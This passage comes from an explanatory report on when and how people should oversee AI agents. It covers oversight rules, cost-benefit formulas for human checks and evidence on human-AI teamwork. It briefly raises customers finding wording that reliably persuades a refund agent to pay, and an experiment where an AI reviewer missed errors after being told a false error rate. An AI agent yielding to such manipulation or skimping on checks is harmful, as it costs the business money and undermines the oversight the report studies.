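Uncertainty rises from skill to expertise, and she sees it as the main reason to keep people involved. An algorithm can account only for the variables its designers thought of, so a route planner that has no data on an accident will send drivers into the queue.

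Cummings wrote that knowledge-based reasoning was "for now" beyond computers. That is no longer true in general, since agents now complete many of METR's longer tasks, which include debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes new problems. Her point about missing information holds up better. The loan officer who knew about the factory closure could correct the system however well it reasoned. But an agent that has just read all 60 files may know more about the billing program than the programmer who supervises it.

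Some experimental evidence supports the rule. Cummings cites a study in which one operator supervised several robots searching an area. Letting the operator coach the automation improved results by up to 50% compared with leaving it alone.

Many managers seem to share the intuition behind the rule. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, asking each to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. About half, chosen at random, read that the work consisted of standardised, clearly structured tasks such as data maintenance or recurring customer enquiries. The rest read that it required professional judgement, contextual knowledge and independent problem-solving, as in preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring someone, and how important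 it would be for a human to review the AI's results critically.

Complexity lowered the managers' willingness to use AI by 0.54 points. It raised the importance they gave to human review by only 0.15 points, partly because the average was already 4.32 for simple tasks. So the managers considered review important for nearly everything, including data maintenance. If they reviewed all of that work, they would have little time left for the complex cases.

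The experiment can't show which property of the complex tasks mattered to managers. Rost and Stephany predicted the result because errors in context-dependent work may be harder to detect and have worse consequences, a rationale that combines difficulty of checking with stakes. They also measured what managers say about a hypothetical case, and a manager can value review highly even if no one in the firm does it well.

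The rule's main weakness is that people find it harder to identify and correct an AI system's errors as tasks become more complex, as Irons and colleagues point out. Suppose a system makes 2 mistakes in 100 simple tasks and 20 in 100 complex ones. A reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes in the simple tasks but only 5% in the complex ones prevents about two mistakes in the simple tasks and one in the complex ones. A good test of the rule would keep the AI system and the reviewers' time the same, increase the complexity, and count the errors people remove and the errors they introduce. If the net benefit grows with complexity, the rule is right. If the detection rate falls faster than the number of errors rises, complex tasks need something other than more review of the same kind.

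### Stakes and reversibility

The second rule ignores complexity and bases the amount of oversight on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. Under this rule, a harmless mistake needs no reviewer, however complicated it is, but even a simple mistake can need one because it can be a disaster. The rule is also practical, since a company often doesn't know how frequently its AI system is wrong but can usually tell a payment of $200 from one of $200,000.

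Earlier research gives the rule some support. Irons and colleagues note that Parasuraman's team recommended low to moderate automation of decisions and actions when stakes are high, because it is hard to take over after a failure. They also argue, on grounds of fairness, that people should have control over the decisions for which others hold them responsible.

The rule explains why the shop has a refund limit at all, but $200 is only the amount at risk in one payment. If customers discover a wording that always persuades the agent to pay, the shop may lose $200 a thousand times before anyone checks the total. A daily limit on total refunds would address this better than having a person approve each one.

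The loan refusal shows why a bank that sorts its decisions by reversibility alone might supervise the wrong ones. The bank can reverse a refusal at any time by offering the loan, but someone first has to notice the mistake, and a wrongly refused application looks just like a rightly refused one. This is a silent error, a wrong result with no visible sign of failure. By contrast, the bank finds out about a wrongly approved loan when the borrower stops paying.

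In the migration, the agent can edit a separate copy of the program, which the company can throw away if the work goes badly. The stakes rise when the company releases the new version to customers, so the rule calls for a human decision at that point. But the rule doesn't help the reviewer find the mistakes in the 60 changed files.

Complexity also makes stakes harder to judge. Renaming the address field looked harmless until it affected sales tax. Records of past failures could help establish whether stakes are a good guide to how much oversight a task needs. They are if most serious harm comes from a few kinds of action that people could have recognised beforehand, such as deleting data or moving money. But if harm often starts with steps that everyone rated as minor, people need to understand how the steps connect before they can judge the stakes.

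### Plans and results instead of steps

The third rule is that people should oversee the work as a whole rather than approve each step. If the migration takes 400 commands and the programmer spends 20 seconds approving each, the approvals take more than two hours, and the programmer may never see the change as a whole. That time would be better spent agreeing on a plan, watching for signs of trouble and reviewing the finished work, with the power to stop the agent at any point.

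Besides saving time, reviewing a plan can reveal mistakes that step-by-step approval misses. When a task has high coordinative complexity, a mistake may lie in the relation between steps. The edit to the address file and the unchanged tax file are each correct alone, but together they produce a wrong bill. Someone who approves one edit at a time could read each carefully and still miss the mistake, whereas a plan that lists which files use the address field would show it.

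Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent already seem to work somewhat like this, approving fewer individual actions and interrupting more often. Irons and colleagues describe a related approach for large-scale work, in which a person sets rules or decides on a whole batch of cases at once. For the refund agent, the plan is the refund policy, and a manager can review a sample of payments.

The rule fits the loan refusal less well. It is meant to spare reviewers from long sequences of actions, but each loan assessment has few steps. The result is a letter that gives the officer almost nothing to check. The evidence she needs is in the steps that led to it, such as which months of sales the system counted, so following the rule could leave her with too little information.

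An agent may still depart from an approved plan when it meets something unexpected, which is likely in a task with high dynamic complexity. It may also do permanent damage before anyone reviews the result. If the migration includes a command that deletes old billing records, a final review comes too late to prevent the loss. The rule should therefore still require individual approval for the few steps that nobody can undo.

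Researchers could test this rule by planting errors in an agent's work and giving two groups of reviewers the same total time. One group would approve every step, and the other would approve only the plan and the result. The rule predicts that the second group will do better mainly at catching mistakes in how steps fit together, so the planted errors should include those as well as mistakes within single steps. If step-by-step reviewers catch more of both kinds, or prevent more damage because they act sooner, the rule is wrong.

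### Delegate only what someone can oversee

The fourth rule is that people should give an AI system a task only if someone can tell whether it is doing the task properly and can stop it when it isn't. This is a broader version of a concern that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025) raise in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, so developers should not build agents that operate entirely without human constraint. The rule would not allow the full autonomy that Feng and colleagues would consider for work too complex to follow.

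The case for this rule is that an organisation should have to show that it can supervise a system before it decides to use it. The other three rules cover only how to supervise a system already chosen. The legal scholar Ben Green makes a similar demand of governments, because officials often cannot provide the oversight that policies require.

For the migration, the rule mainly constrains the design. A programmer who can't review 60 files together may be able to review six changes of ten files each, if the program runs correctly after each change. If the files are too closely connected to divide this way, the company has a reason to write better tests before it starts.

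The loan refusal is harder. The bank could estimate how often the system wrongly refuses people by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would have turned down and seeing who repays. Without a check like this, a strict reading of the rule would forbid the bank from delegating refusals. But the bank can't see the wrong refusals of its human officers either, and if they make more of them than the system does, keeping the decision with people doesn't protect applicants. So the rule needs a comparison with whoever would otherwise do the work, which its strict form lacks.

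What the rule forbids also depends on what counts as oversight. If oversight means approving or interrupting an action, the rule would ban the system that steers fighter aircraft away from the ground to save pilots' lives, because nobody has time to intervene. If it includes anticipatory oversight, the rule allows that system and forbids much less, mainly open-ended work in which nobody can say in advance what the agent might do or tell afterwards whether it did it well.

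Accident records would support the rule if they showed that severe failures cluster in tasks that no one could follow. The strongest evidence against it would be a system that people cannot follow but whose results they can measure, and that does less harm over many years than the people it replaced.

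## When is a human check worth its cost?

A company that has handed a task to an AI system still has to decide whether to pay someone to check the result. In the simplest version of this decision, the company compares the price of a check with the loss it would prevent. That takes four numbers:

- *p* is the probability that the result is wrong.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of errors that the reviewer catches and puts right.
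- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- *c* is the cost of the review.

Without a check, the company loses *p* × *L* on an average task. The check prevents a share *d* of that loss, so it pays when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. Here are some illustrative numbers for the online shop's refunds and the 60-file code migration:

| | *p* | *d* | *L* | *c* | Loss prevented | Does the check pay? |
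|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.02 | 0.9 | $200 | $2 | $3.60 | Yes, by $1.60 |
| Migration | 0.20 | 0.3 | $2,000 | $150 | $120 | No, it loses $30 |
| Migration with better checking | 0.20 | 0.6 | $2,000 | $150 | $240 | Yes, by $90 |

The migration is ten times as likely as the refund to contain an error, and each error costs ten times as much. Even so, at the lower detection rate only the refund is worth checking. Checking the migration becomes worth the cost when the reviewer catches more than 37.5% of errors. The company might reach that rate by splitting the work into smaller batches.

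If the check costs more than it saves, the company still expects to lose $400 on each migration. It may then do better to keep the work with its programmers, depending on how much the agent saves and how many mistakes the programmers would make.

### The cost of rejecting good work

Reviewers also reject results that were fine. Let *f* be the share of sound results that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and *k* the cost of each wrong rejection. The check now pays when

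*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *k*

Most refund requests are valid, so even a small *f* matters. Suppose the clerk refuses 5% of valid requests, and each of these refusals costs the shop $30 in complaints and lost business. This adds 0.98 × 0.05 × $30 = $1.47 to the cost of each check and leaves a net saving of 13 cents, but at 6% the check would lose money.

False alarms from software use up reviewers' time in a similar way. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags mistakes in US food benefits. In its main scenario, the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of the detectable errors are fixed. Reviewers also spend time on the one flag in five that is false and on corrections that fail.

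To estimate *d* and *f*, an organisation has to test its reviewers on both flawed and sound cases. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) calculates that testing a reviewer on 100 of each would still leave a standard error of about 0.25 in the estimate of their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell flawed cases from sound ones. For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.6 and no bias towards accepting or rejecting, one standard error either way corresponds to a range of about 75% to 82% of errors caught.

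### Why the value of a check can rise and then fall

As a task becomes more complex, *p* and *c* usually rise and *d* falls. The next table shows how these changes might combine if an uncaught error always costs $2,000:

| Task | *p* | *d* | *c* | Loss prevented | Net value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.02 | 0.9 | $10 | $36 | $26 |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 0.7 | $50 | $140 | $90 |
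| Hard | 0.20 | 0.3 | $150 | $120 | −$30 |
| Very hard | 0.40 | 0.1 | $300 | $80 | −$220 |

Checking gains value between the simple and moderate tasks because errors become more common faster than they become harder to find. After that, checking loses value because detection falls too quickly for the rise in errors to make up for it. The turning point depends on the numbers used, and if *L* also grows with complexity, a check may keep gaining value for longer.

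*c* rises partly because a reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning behind a result before judging it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), about scientists who delegate research to agents, claims that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it. This won't be true of every script, but it fits the engineer who had to rethink a whole chip layout to place the last five wires. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that regulated firms save money when an AI system copies fields out of documents, even if someone reviews every output, because checking is much cheaper than doing the work. In work that depends on judgement, it argues, checking costs nearly as much as deciding, so full review uses up the saving.

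Automated tests can lower *c* even on a complex task. In an example from *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), an agent with a good test suite can test and correct its own work on a new algorithm, but a person still has to read a standard report even though little in it is new.

### How errors accumulate

Small risks add up over the steps of a long task, as they did over the 60 files of the migration. If each step independently has a probability *e* of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. At 1% per step, the chance over 50 steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. It passes 50% at 69 steps.

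In practice, an agent's errors are not independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls the formula a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, because runs tend to go either well or very badly. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error.

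Time-horizon curves seemed to point the opposite way, but they can't establish that an agent's failure rate declines during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord first proposed that the rate is constant, then concluded from these curves in 2026 that it probably declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%. The average risk at the start is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have already failed, so the average risk among the surviving runs is only about 2.2%, even though no task has become safer.

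Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models did the same task at two lengths. When asked for twice as many steps, the models were less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared. A company that measures a 1% error rate on short tasks may therefore underestimate the risk of a long one, even if its arithmetic is correct.

### Checking midway or at the end

A midway check can stop an early error before the agent builds on it. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps with a 1% risk at each, and after an error it has to redo everything from that point. With one check at the end, it redoes about 11 steps on average. With another check at step 25, it redoes about six. The extra check pays if it takes less time than redoing five steps. At a risk of 0.1% per step, it saves less than one step and is probably not worth the interruption. (These figures assume perfect checks and ignore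 errors in the redone work.)

Zhou, Roy and colleagues developed a fuller version of this calculation in *When Should Users Check?* (2025). They first watched eight people supervise agents. Most confirmed the result, looked for the first mistake, corrected it and waited for the agent to redo the rest. The researchers' model estimates how long each stage takes and works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks that minimises the total time.

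They then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, it cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. The time fell by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider at once.

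These savings come from trials that contained an error. When the agent makes no mistakes, an extra check only adds time, so the benefit should shrink as agents improve. Zhou and colleagues also assume that a person who checks will recognise an error, but in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight people, the person missed one.

Errors often enter early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs from their main dataset, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 59% of these runs, the model placed the origin within one step of the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. Because the study covers only failed runs, it can't show how many successful runs an early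 check would have interrupted needlessly.

Finding an error early isn't always enough to fix it. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to a saved state would have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (2026) therefore treats recovery as two decisions: which saved state to return to, and how to redo the discarded work, for example with new instructions or a different model.

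### How much checking a worker chooses

So far *d* and *c* have been fixed, but a reviewer can vary how carefully they check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking it. One of its formulas for the detection rate is *d* = 1 − e^(−*αs*), where *s* is effort from 0 to 1, *α* is the worker's skill at checking and e is the mathematical constant. If *α* is 2, half effort catches 63% of errors and full effort catches 86%. The worker stops adding effort when the burden of a little more would outweigh the losses it prevents.

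A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand, which takes time and may also fail. Workers do everything by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check, depending on their speed and their skill at checking.

The switch between these patterns can be abrupt. In the model, the benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of tasks the worker delegates. If handing over one task is slightly better for the worker than doing it, handing over all of them is better still. Huang and colleagues' illustrative values show what can happen at that point. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. By their formulas, a worker who is fairly quick at manual work switches when their checking skill reaches about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1:

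| | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the switch, all by hand | None needed | None to catch | 75% |
| Just above it, as the worker prefers | 75% of the maximum | 35% | 74% |
| Just above it, as the institution prefers | The maximum | 41% | 76% |

A tiny improvement in checking skill thus makes results slightly worse. The worker accepts this because delegating saves effort. The institution has nearly twice as much at stake in each result and bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort, so it would want the worker to check as thoroughly as possible. With that much checking, it would gain from the delegation instead of losing.

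A better AI system can also make the results worse. Suppose the system's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, and the same worker has almost no skill at checking. When the system was 65% accurate, the worker did everything by hand and was right 75% of the time. At 70%, the worker finds it worthwhile to delegate everything without checking, so overall accuracy falls from 75% to 70%.

Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for checking reduces these losses, provided the institution can observe how much checking they do. Counting approvals would not be enough to measure this.

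The abruptness depends partly on how the researchers set up the model. When they add a penalty that rises steeply with heavy delegation, the worker moves gradually from manual work to full delegation. When they let tasks vary in difficulty, the boundaries between good and bad outcomes also become smoother. The conflict between worker and institution remains in both cases. The researchers have not tested the theory on a workforce. They fit it to one clinician's reading of 38 chest X-rays and infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI system's errors, but they present this only as an illustration of how to estimate the model's parameters.

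### Checking everything or nothing

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares the time spent checking with the time lost to errors. Suppose a worker takes five minutes on average to find an error in an AI draft that contains one, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and a missed error counts as a loss of 600 minutes. Under Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, a worker who knows the true error rate checks just long enough to let errors through in 0.85% of drafts. If the AI's error rate then falls from 10% to 5%, the worker spends about three and a half minutes less checking each draft, and just as many errors reach the client. This exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors.

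Overestimating a system's reliability makes the work look more efficient. In the same example, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes.

Lijo used an AI reviewer, a Claude model from Anthropic, to test the role of belief. The reviewer checked one-page briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up the source of each figure. Some briefs had a planted error. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. Nine lookups would take 27 minutes and catch any planted error, so a full check breaks even when 4.5% of briefs (27/600) contain an error.

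In 96% of 120 reviews, the AI reviewer checked either every figure or none. When Lijo told it that 2% of drafts were wrong, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5% it checked every figure in about half of reviews, and at 10% or more it always did. Partial checking would have been slightly better at the low error rates, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

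Lijo then gave the reviewer drafts, 30% of which were wrong, but told it the error rate was 3%. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. The reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the errors it missed added 135 minutes. Also telling it to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference.

The experiment shows that an organisation that uses one AI system to check another can lose most of the benefit by giving the reviewer the wrong error rate. It covers only one model, which had the costs written into its instructions, so it can't show how people would behave.

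### When nobody knows the error rate

An organisation rarely knows *p* when it first uses a system, but it can estimate *p* by auditing a sample. Before it stops checking, it needs about 3/*q* audits in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*. Lijo's 4.5% threshold would require about 67 such audits. For the refund agent, checking breaks even at an error rate of 1.1%, so the shop would need about 270. The results apply only to the same kind of task and may not hold for a new version of the model. Dishonest claims may also become more common if customers learn that nobody is checking.

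Audits underestimate the failure rate on tasks that are hard to check. If 20% of migrations contain an error and the auditor catches 30% of those errors, the company sees a failure rate of only 6%. If it then uses 6% as *p* in the formula, a $150 check seems to prevent just $36 of losses. A low detection rate makes the agent look more reliable than it is, and the check even less worthwhile. To correct for this, the company needs an independent estimate of the detection rate *d*, for instance from planted errors.

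### Rare disasters

The single figure for *L* can hide a few enormous losses. Suppose one migration in 1,000 also destroys the company's billing records, at a cost of $1 million. If a reviewer catches 30% of these mistakes, the check prevents another $300 of loss per migration on average, which makes the original migration check easily worth its cost. But the company could complete hundreds of migrations without such a loss, and it would need about 3,000 clean ones to be confident that the risk is below one in 1,000.

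Averages are also the wrong basis for the decision if the company would not survive the loss. Lijo assumes that workers care only about the average. Zhou and colleagues count only time, but they suggest that high-stakes actions might need a mandatory check however accurate the system appears. A tested backup might protect the billing records better than a reviewer would, because it reduces *L* even when nobody notices the mistake.

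### Losses to other people, and values without a price

The answer also depends on whose losses count. When a bank wrongly refuses a restaurant a loan, it might lose $3,000 in interest, while the owner loses a business worth $100,000. If 5% of refusals are wrong and a $100 review catches 40% of them, each review saves the bank an average of $60, which is less than it costs. If the owner's loss is included, the average saving is $2,060. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore check too little, for much the same reason as the worker in Huang and colleagues' model.

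Even with everyone's financial losses included, the only benefit of a check in the formula is the errors it prevents. An applicant whom the bank correctly refuses may still have a right to know the reasons, to respond, and to have someone consider the response. In the formula, hearing this applicant is a cost with no benefit, because there was no error to find. Someone could add a price for dignity or for the right to be heard, but any particular figure would be hard to justify, and a large enough saving would always outweigh it. The alternative is to require the hearing and use the formula only to decide how much further checking to do. Whoever conducts the hearing must then have the time and the authority to change the decision.

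## Do people and AI decide better together than either does alone?

In some jobs, a person and an AI system work on the same decision, instead of the person checking the system's output for errors afterward. For example, a radiologist studies a chest X-ray, sees that an AI system estimates an 80% chance of pneumonia, and writes a diagnosis. A hospital that buys such a system usually hopes for complementarity, meaning that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

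Testing whether people and AI decide better together requires measuring the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Suppose radiologists are right in 75% of cases, the AI in 85%, and radiologists using the AI in 80%. A study that measured only the radiologists, with and without the AI, would report a gain of five percentage points. But the AI alone would have given patients more accurate diagnoses, so the pair doesn't achieve complementarity, which means doing better than either does alone. The gain over the radiologists alone still matters where the law requires a doctor to decide.

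### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It converts different kinds of results, such as accuracy and quality ratings, to one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

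| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

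On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the team did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

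The last two rows show the largest contrast. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with a set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the AI is right when it labels a review fake.

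They also suspect that human-AI teams do badly on decision tasks because of how researchers set the tasks up. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, so in a decision task both partners usually did the whole job. Writing a report is easier to divide, because the person can supply the idea and the AI can write the routine passages. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each partner in advance, and their small average gain could easily be due to chance.

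Two things limit what an organisation can conclude from the average loss. First, the researchers could identify the better partner because they knew the right answers, but a bank that never learns which refused applicants would have repaid can't easily tell whether its officers or its AI system is better. Second, the averages give most errors the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent rare and very serious mistakes.

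### Does newer AI change the result?

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were narrow prediction tools that are now out of date. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, and will rerun the analysis as new studies appear. The first results come from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (*g* = −0.35).

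The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, and the new figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, so the larger loss doesn't show that teamwork has got worse. The new figure also comes from a small part of the evidence, since only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone. Most researchers still leave out this comparison, which could reveal a loss.

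Vaccaro and colleagues have since found that teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task did better against both standards. This is only a correlation, since experiments with such teams may differ from the others in other ways, but it agrees with what the three earlier experiments suggested.

Trials with doctors show that the benefit of AI help can depend heavily on the task. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a trial of 92 physicians deciding how to manage a patient's care, help from GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points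 but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

Combining people and AI again looks more promising for writing than for diagnosis. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, physicians revised a chatbot's explanations of end-of-life care in simulated cases. For both medical validity and empathy, raters preferred the revised explanations to those written by physicians alone or by the chatbot alone.

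### When overruling the AI helps

A team and an AI system can differ in accuracy only where the person changes the AI's answer. If the person always accepts the AI's answer when it matches the one they reached independently, the team beats the AI only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They also show that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the same condition is enough to make the team more accurate than either alone.

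They then apply the idea to seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and gave a final one, so the researchers could count how often the clinicians stood by their own answer and whether they were right:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Rightly overruled the AI | Wrongly overruled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
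| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk on video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

(Clinicians sometimes changed an answer that the AI agreed with, so the last two columns do not account for the whole difference in accuracy.)

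The team beat both partners only in the last three studies, where the clinicians were better than the AI to begin with. This matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the other four studies, clinicians overruled the AI too often, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to a diagnosis. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept the wrong answer between 59% and 84% of the time. Campagner and colleagues call the failure in these studies a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest otherwise, because clinicians whose first answer was right kept it against a wrong AI at least 84% of the time.

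### Radiologists who misjudged the evidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of why experts gain so little from AI. The researchers paid 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. With each X-ray, a radiologist saw an AI system's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI had no access to the history, which included the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray and laboratory test results. The researchers judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

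The AI, a system from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, which made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, which shows that people can hold useful information that the AI lacks.

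Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with someone who combines evidence by the rules of probability. An extra prediction would never make that person's decisions worse on average. The radiologists departed from those rules by giving the AI's predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

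If a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray, the radiologist's reading alone might raise it to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the AI's reading alone might do the same. If the two readings were independent, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, a chance of 94%. But if both rest on the same grey shadow, the AI's reading adds no evidence and the chance is still 80%, so a radiologist who counts the shadow twice will be too sure of the diagnosis.

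Agarwal and colleagues show that people who only underweight the AI still benefit from it, though less than they could, while people who ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own can do worse than they would without the AI.

The researchers then calculated the best way to assign each case, given how the radiologists actually behaved and the cost of their time. Most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Few should go to a radiologist with AI help, which is how hospitals normally use such systems. That number would be much higher if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, so training could change the result.

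Radiologists respond differently to an AI tool as they gain experience with it, but it is unclear whether their decisions improve. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. In the first year they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun to defer to it. Patient death rates barely changed, which fits either explanation.

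### What happens when the task gets harder

The radiologists relied too little on the AI, but people can also rely on it too much when a task becomes laborious. In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) asked 500 people online to look for signs of an epidemic in a fictional city by searching a map of 2,000 social media posts and tagging those about illness. They had up to ten minutes, and an AI suggested posts to look at. About 36% of the posts were relevant in the easy version and about 9% in the hard version. The AI's suggestions were less accurate in the hard version, yet people accepted more of them. Showing people the AI's confidence, or the word that had most influenced it, made no measurable difference.

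Participants could read any suggested post by moving the cursor over it, so checking a suggestion was about as easy in both versions. Only finding relevant posts without help became harder. The experiment suggests that people may rely on AI more because working without it is unpleasant, even if checking its suggestions is no harder than before.

An experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Ha and colleagues summarise, raised the difficulty by giving people larger mazes. In the hard mazes, explanations of the AI's answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that people will use an explanation if it makes checking the answer easier than solving the maze themselves. Tracing a marked route through a large maze is easier than finding one, but in a small maze it saves little effort.

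This may help explain why studies of explanations have reached different results. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 one links them to larger gains over people alone. Only some explanations help people check the AI's answer. For example, a statement that the AI is 87% confident does not show where to look for a mistake.

Far less is known about how experts respond to harder tasks than about how novices do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice, and 20 of them used novices.

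### What a weaker partner can add

As AI systems improve, the same reviewer can go from helping to doing harm. Take a reviewer who corrects 60% of an AI's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| AI accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 9 | 951, up from 900 |
| 99% | 6 | 10 | 986, down from 990 |

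Once the AI's accuracy passes about 98.4%, this reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. Their skill is the same, but there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change wrongly. To stay useful, they would have to overrule the AI less often and choose those cases better.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which a person and an AI can decide better together than either does alone only while the AI is good enough to help the person but not good enough to replace them. This range narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's.

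A weaker partner can therefore contribute most clearly by supplying information the AI lacks, such as the loan officer's knowledge that a local factory has closed. If she gives the system this fact instead of overruling its score, she also avoids the radiologists' problem of weighing two opinions in their heads. Her advantage may not last, because the bank could start feeding local news to the system.

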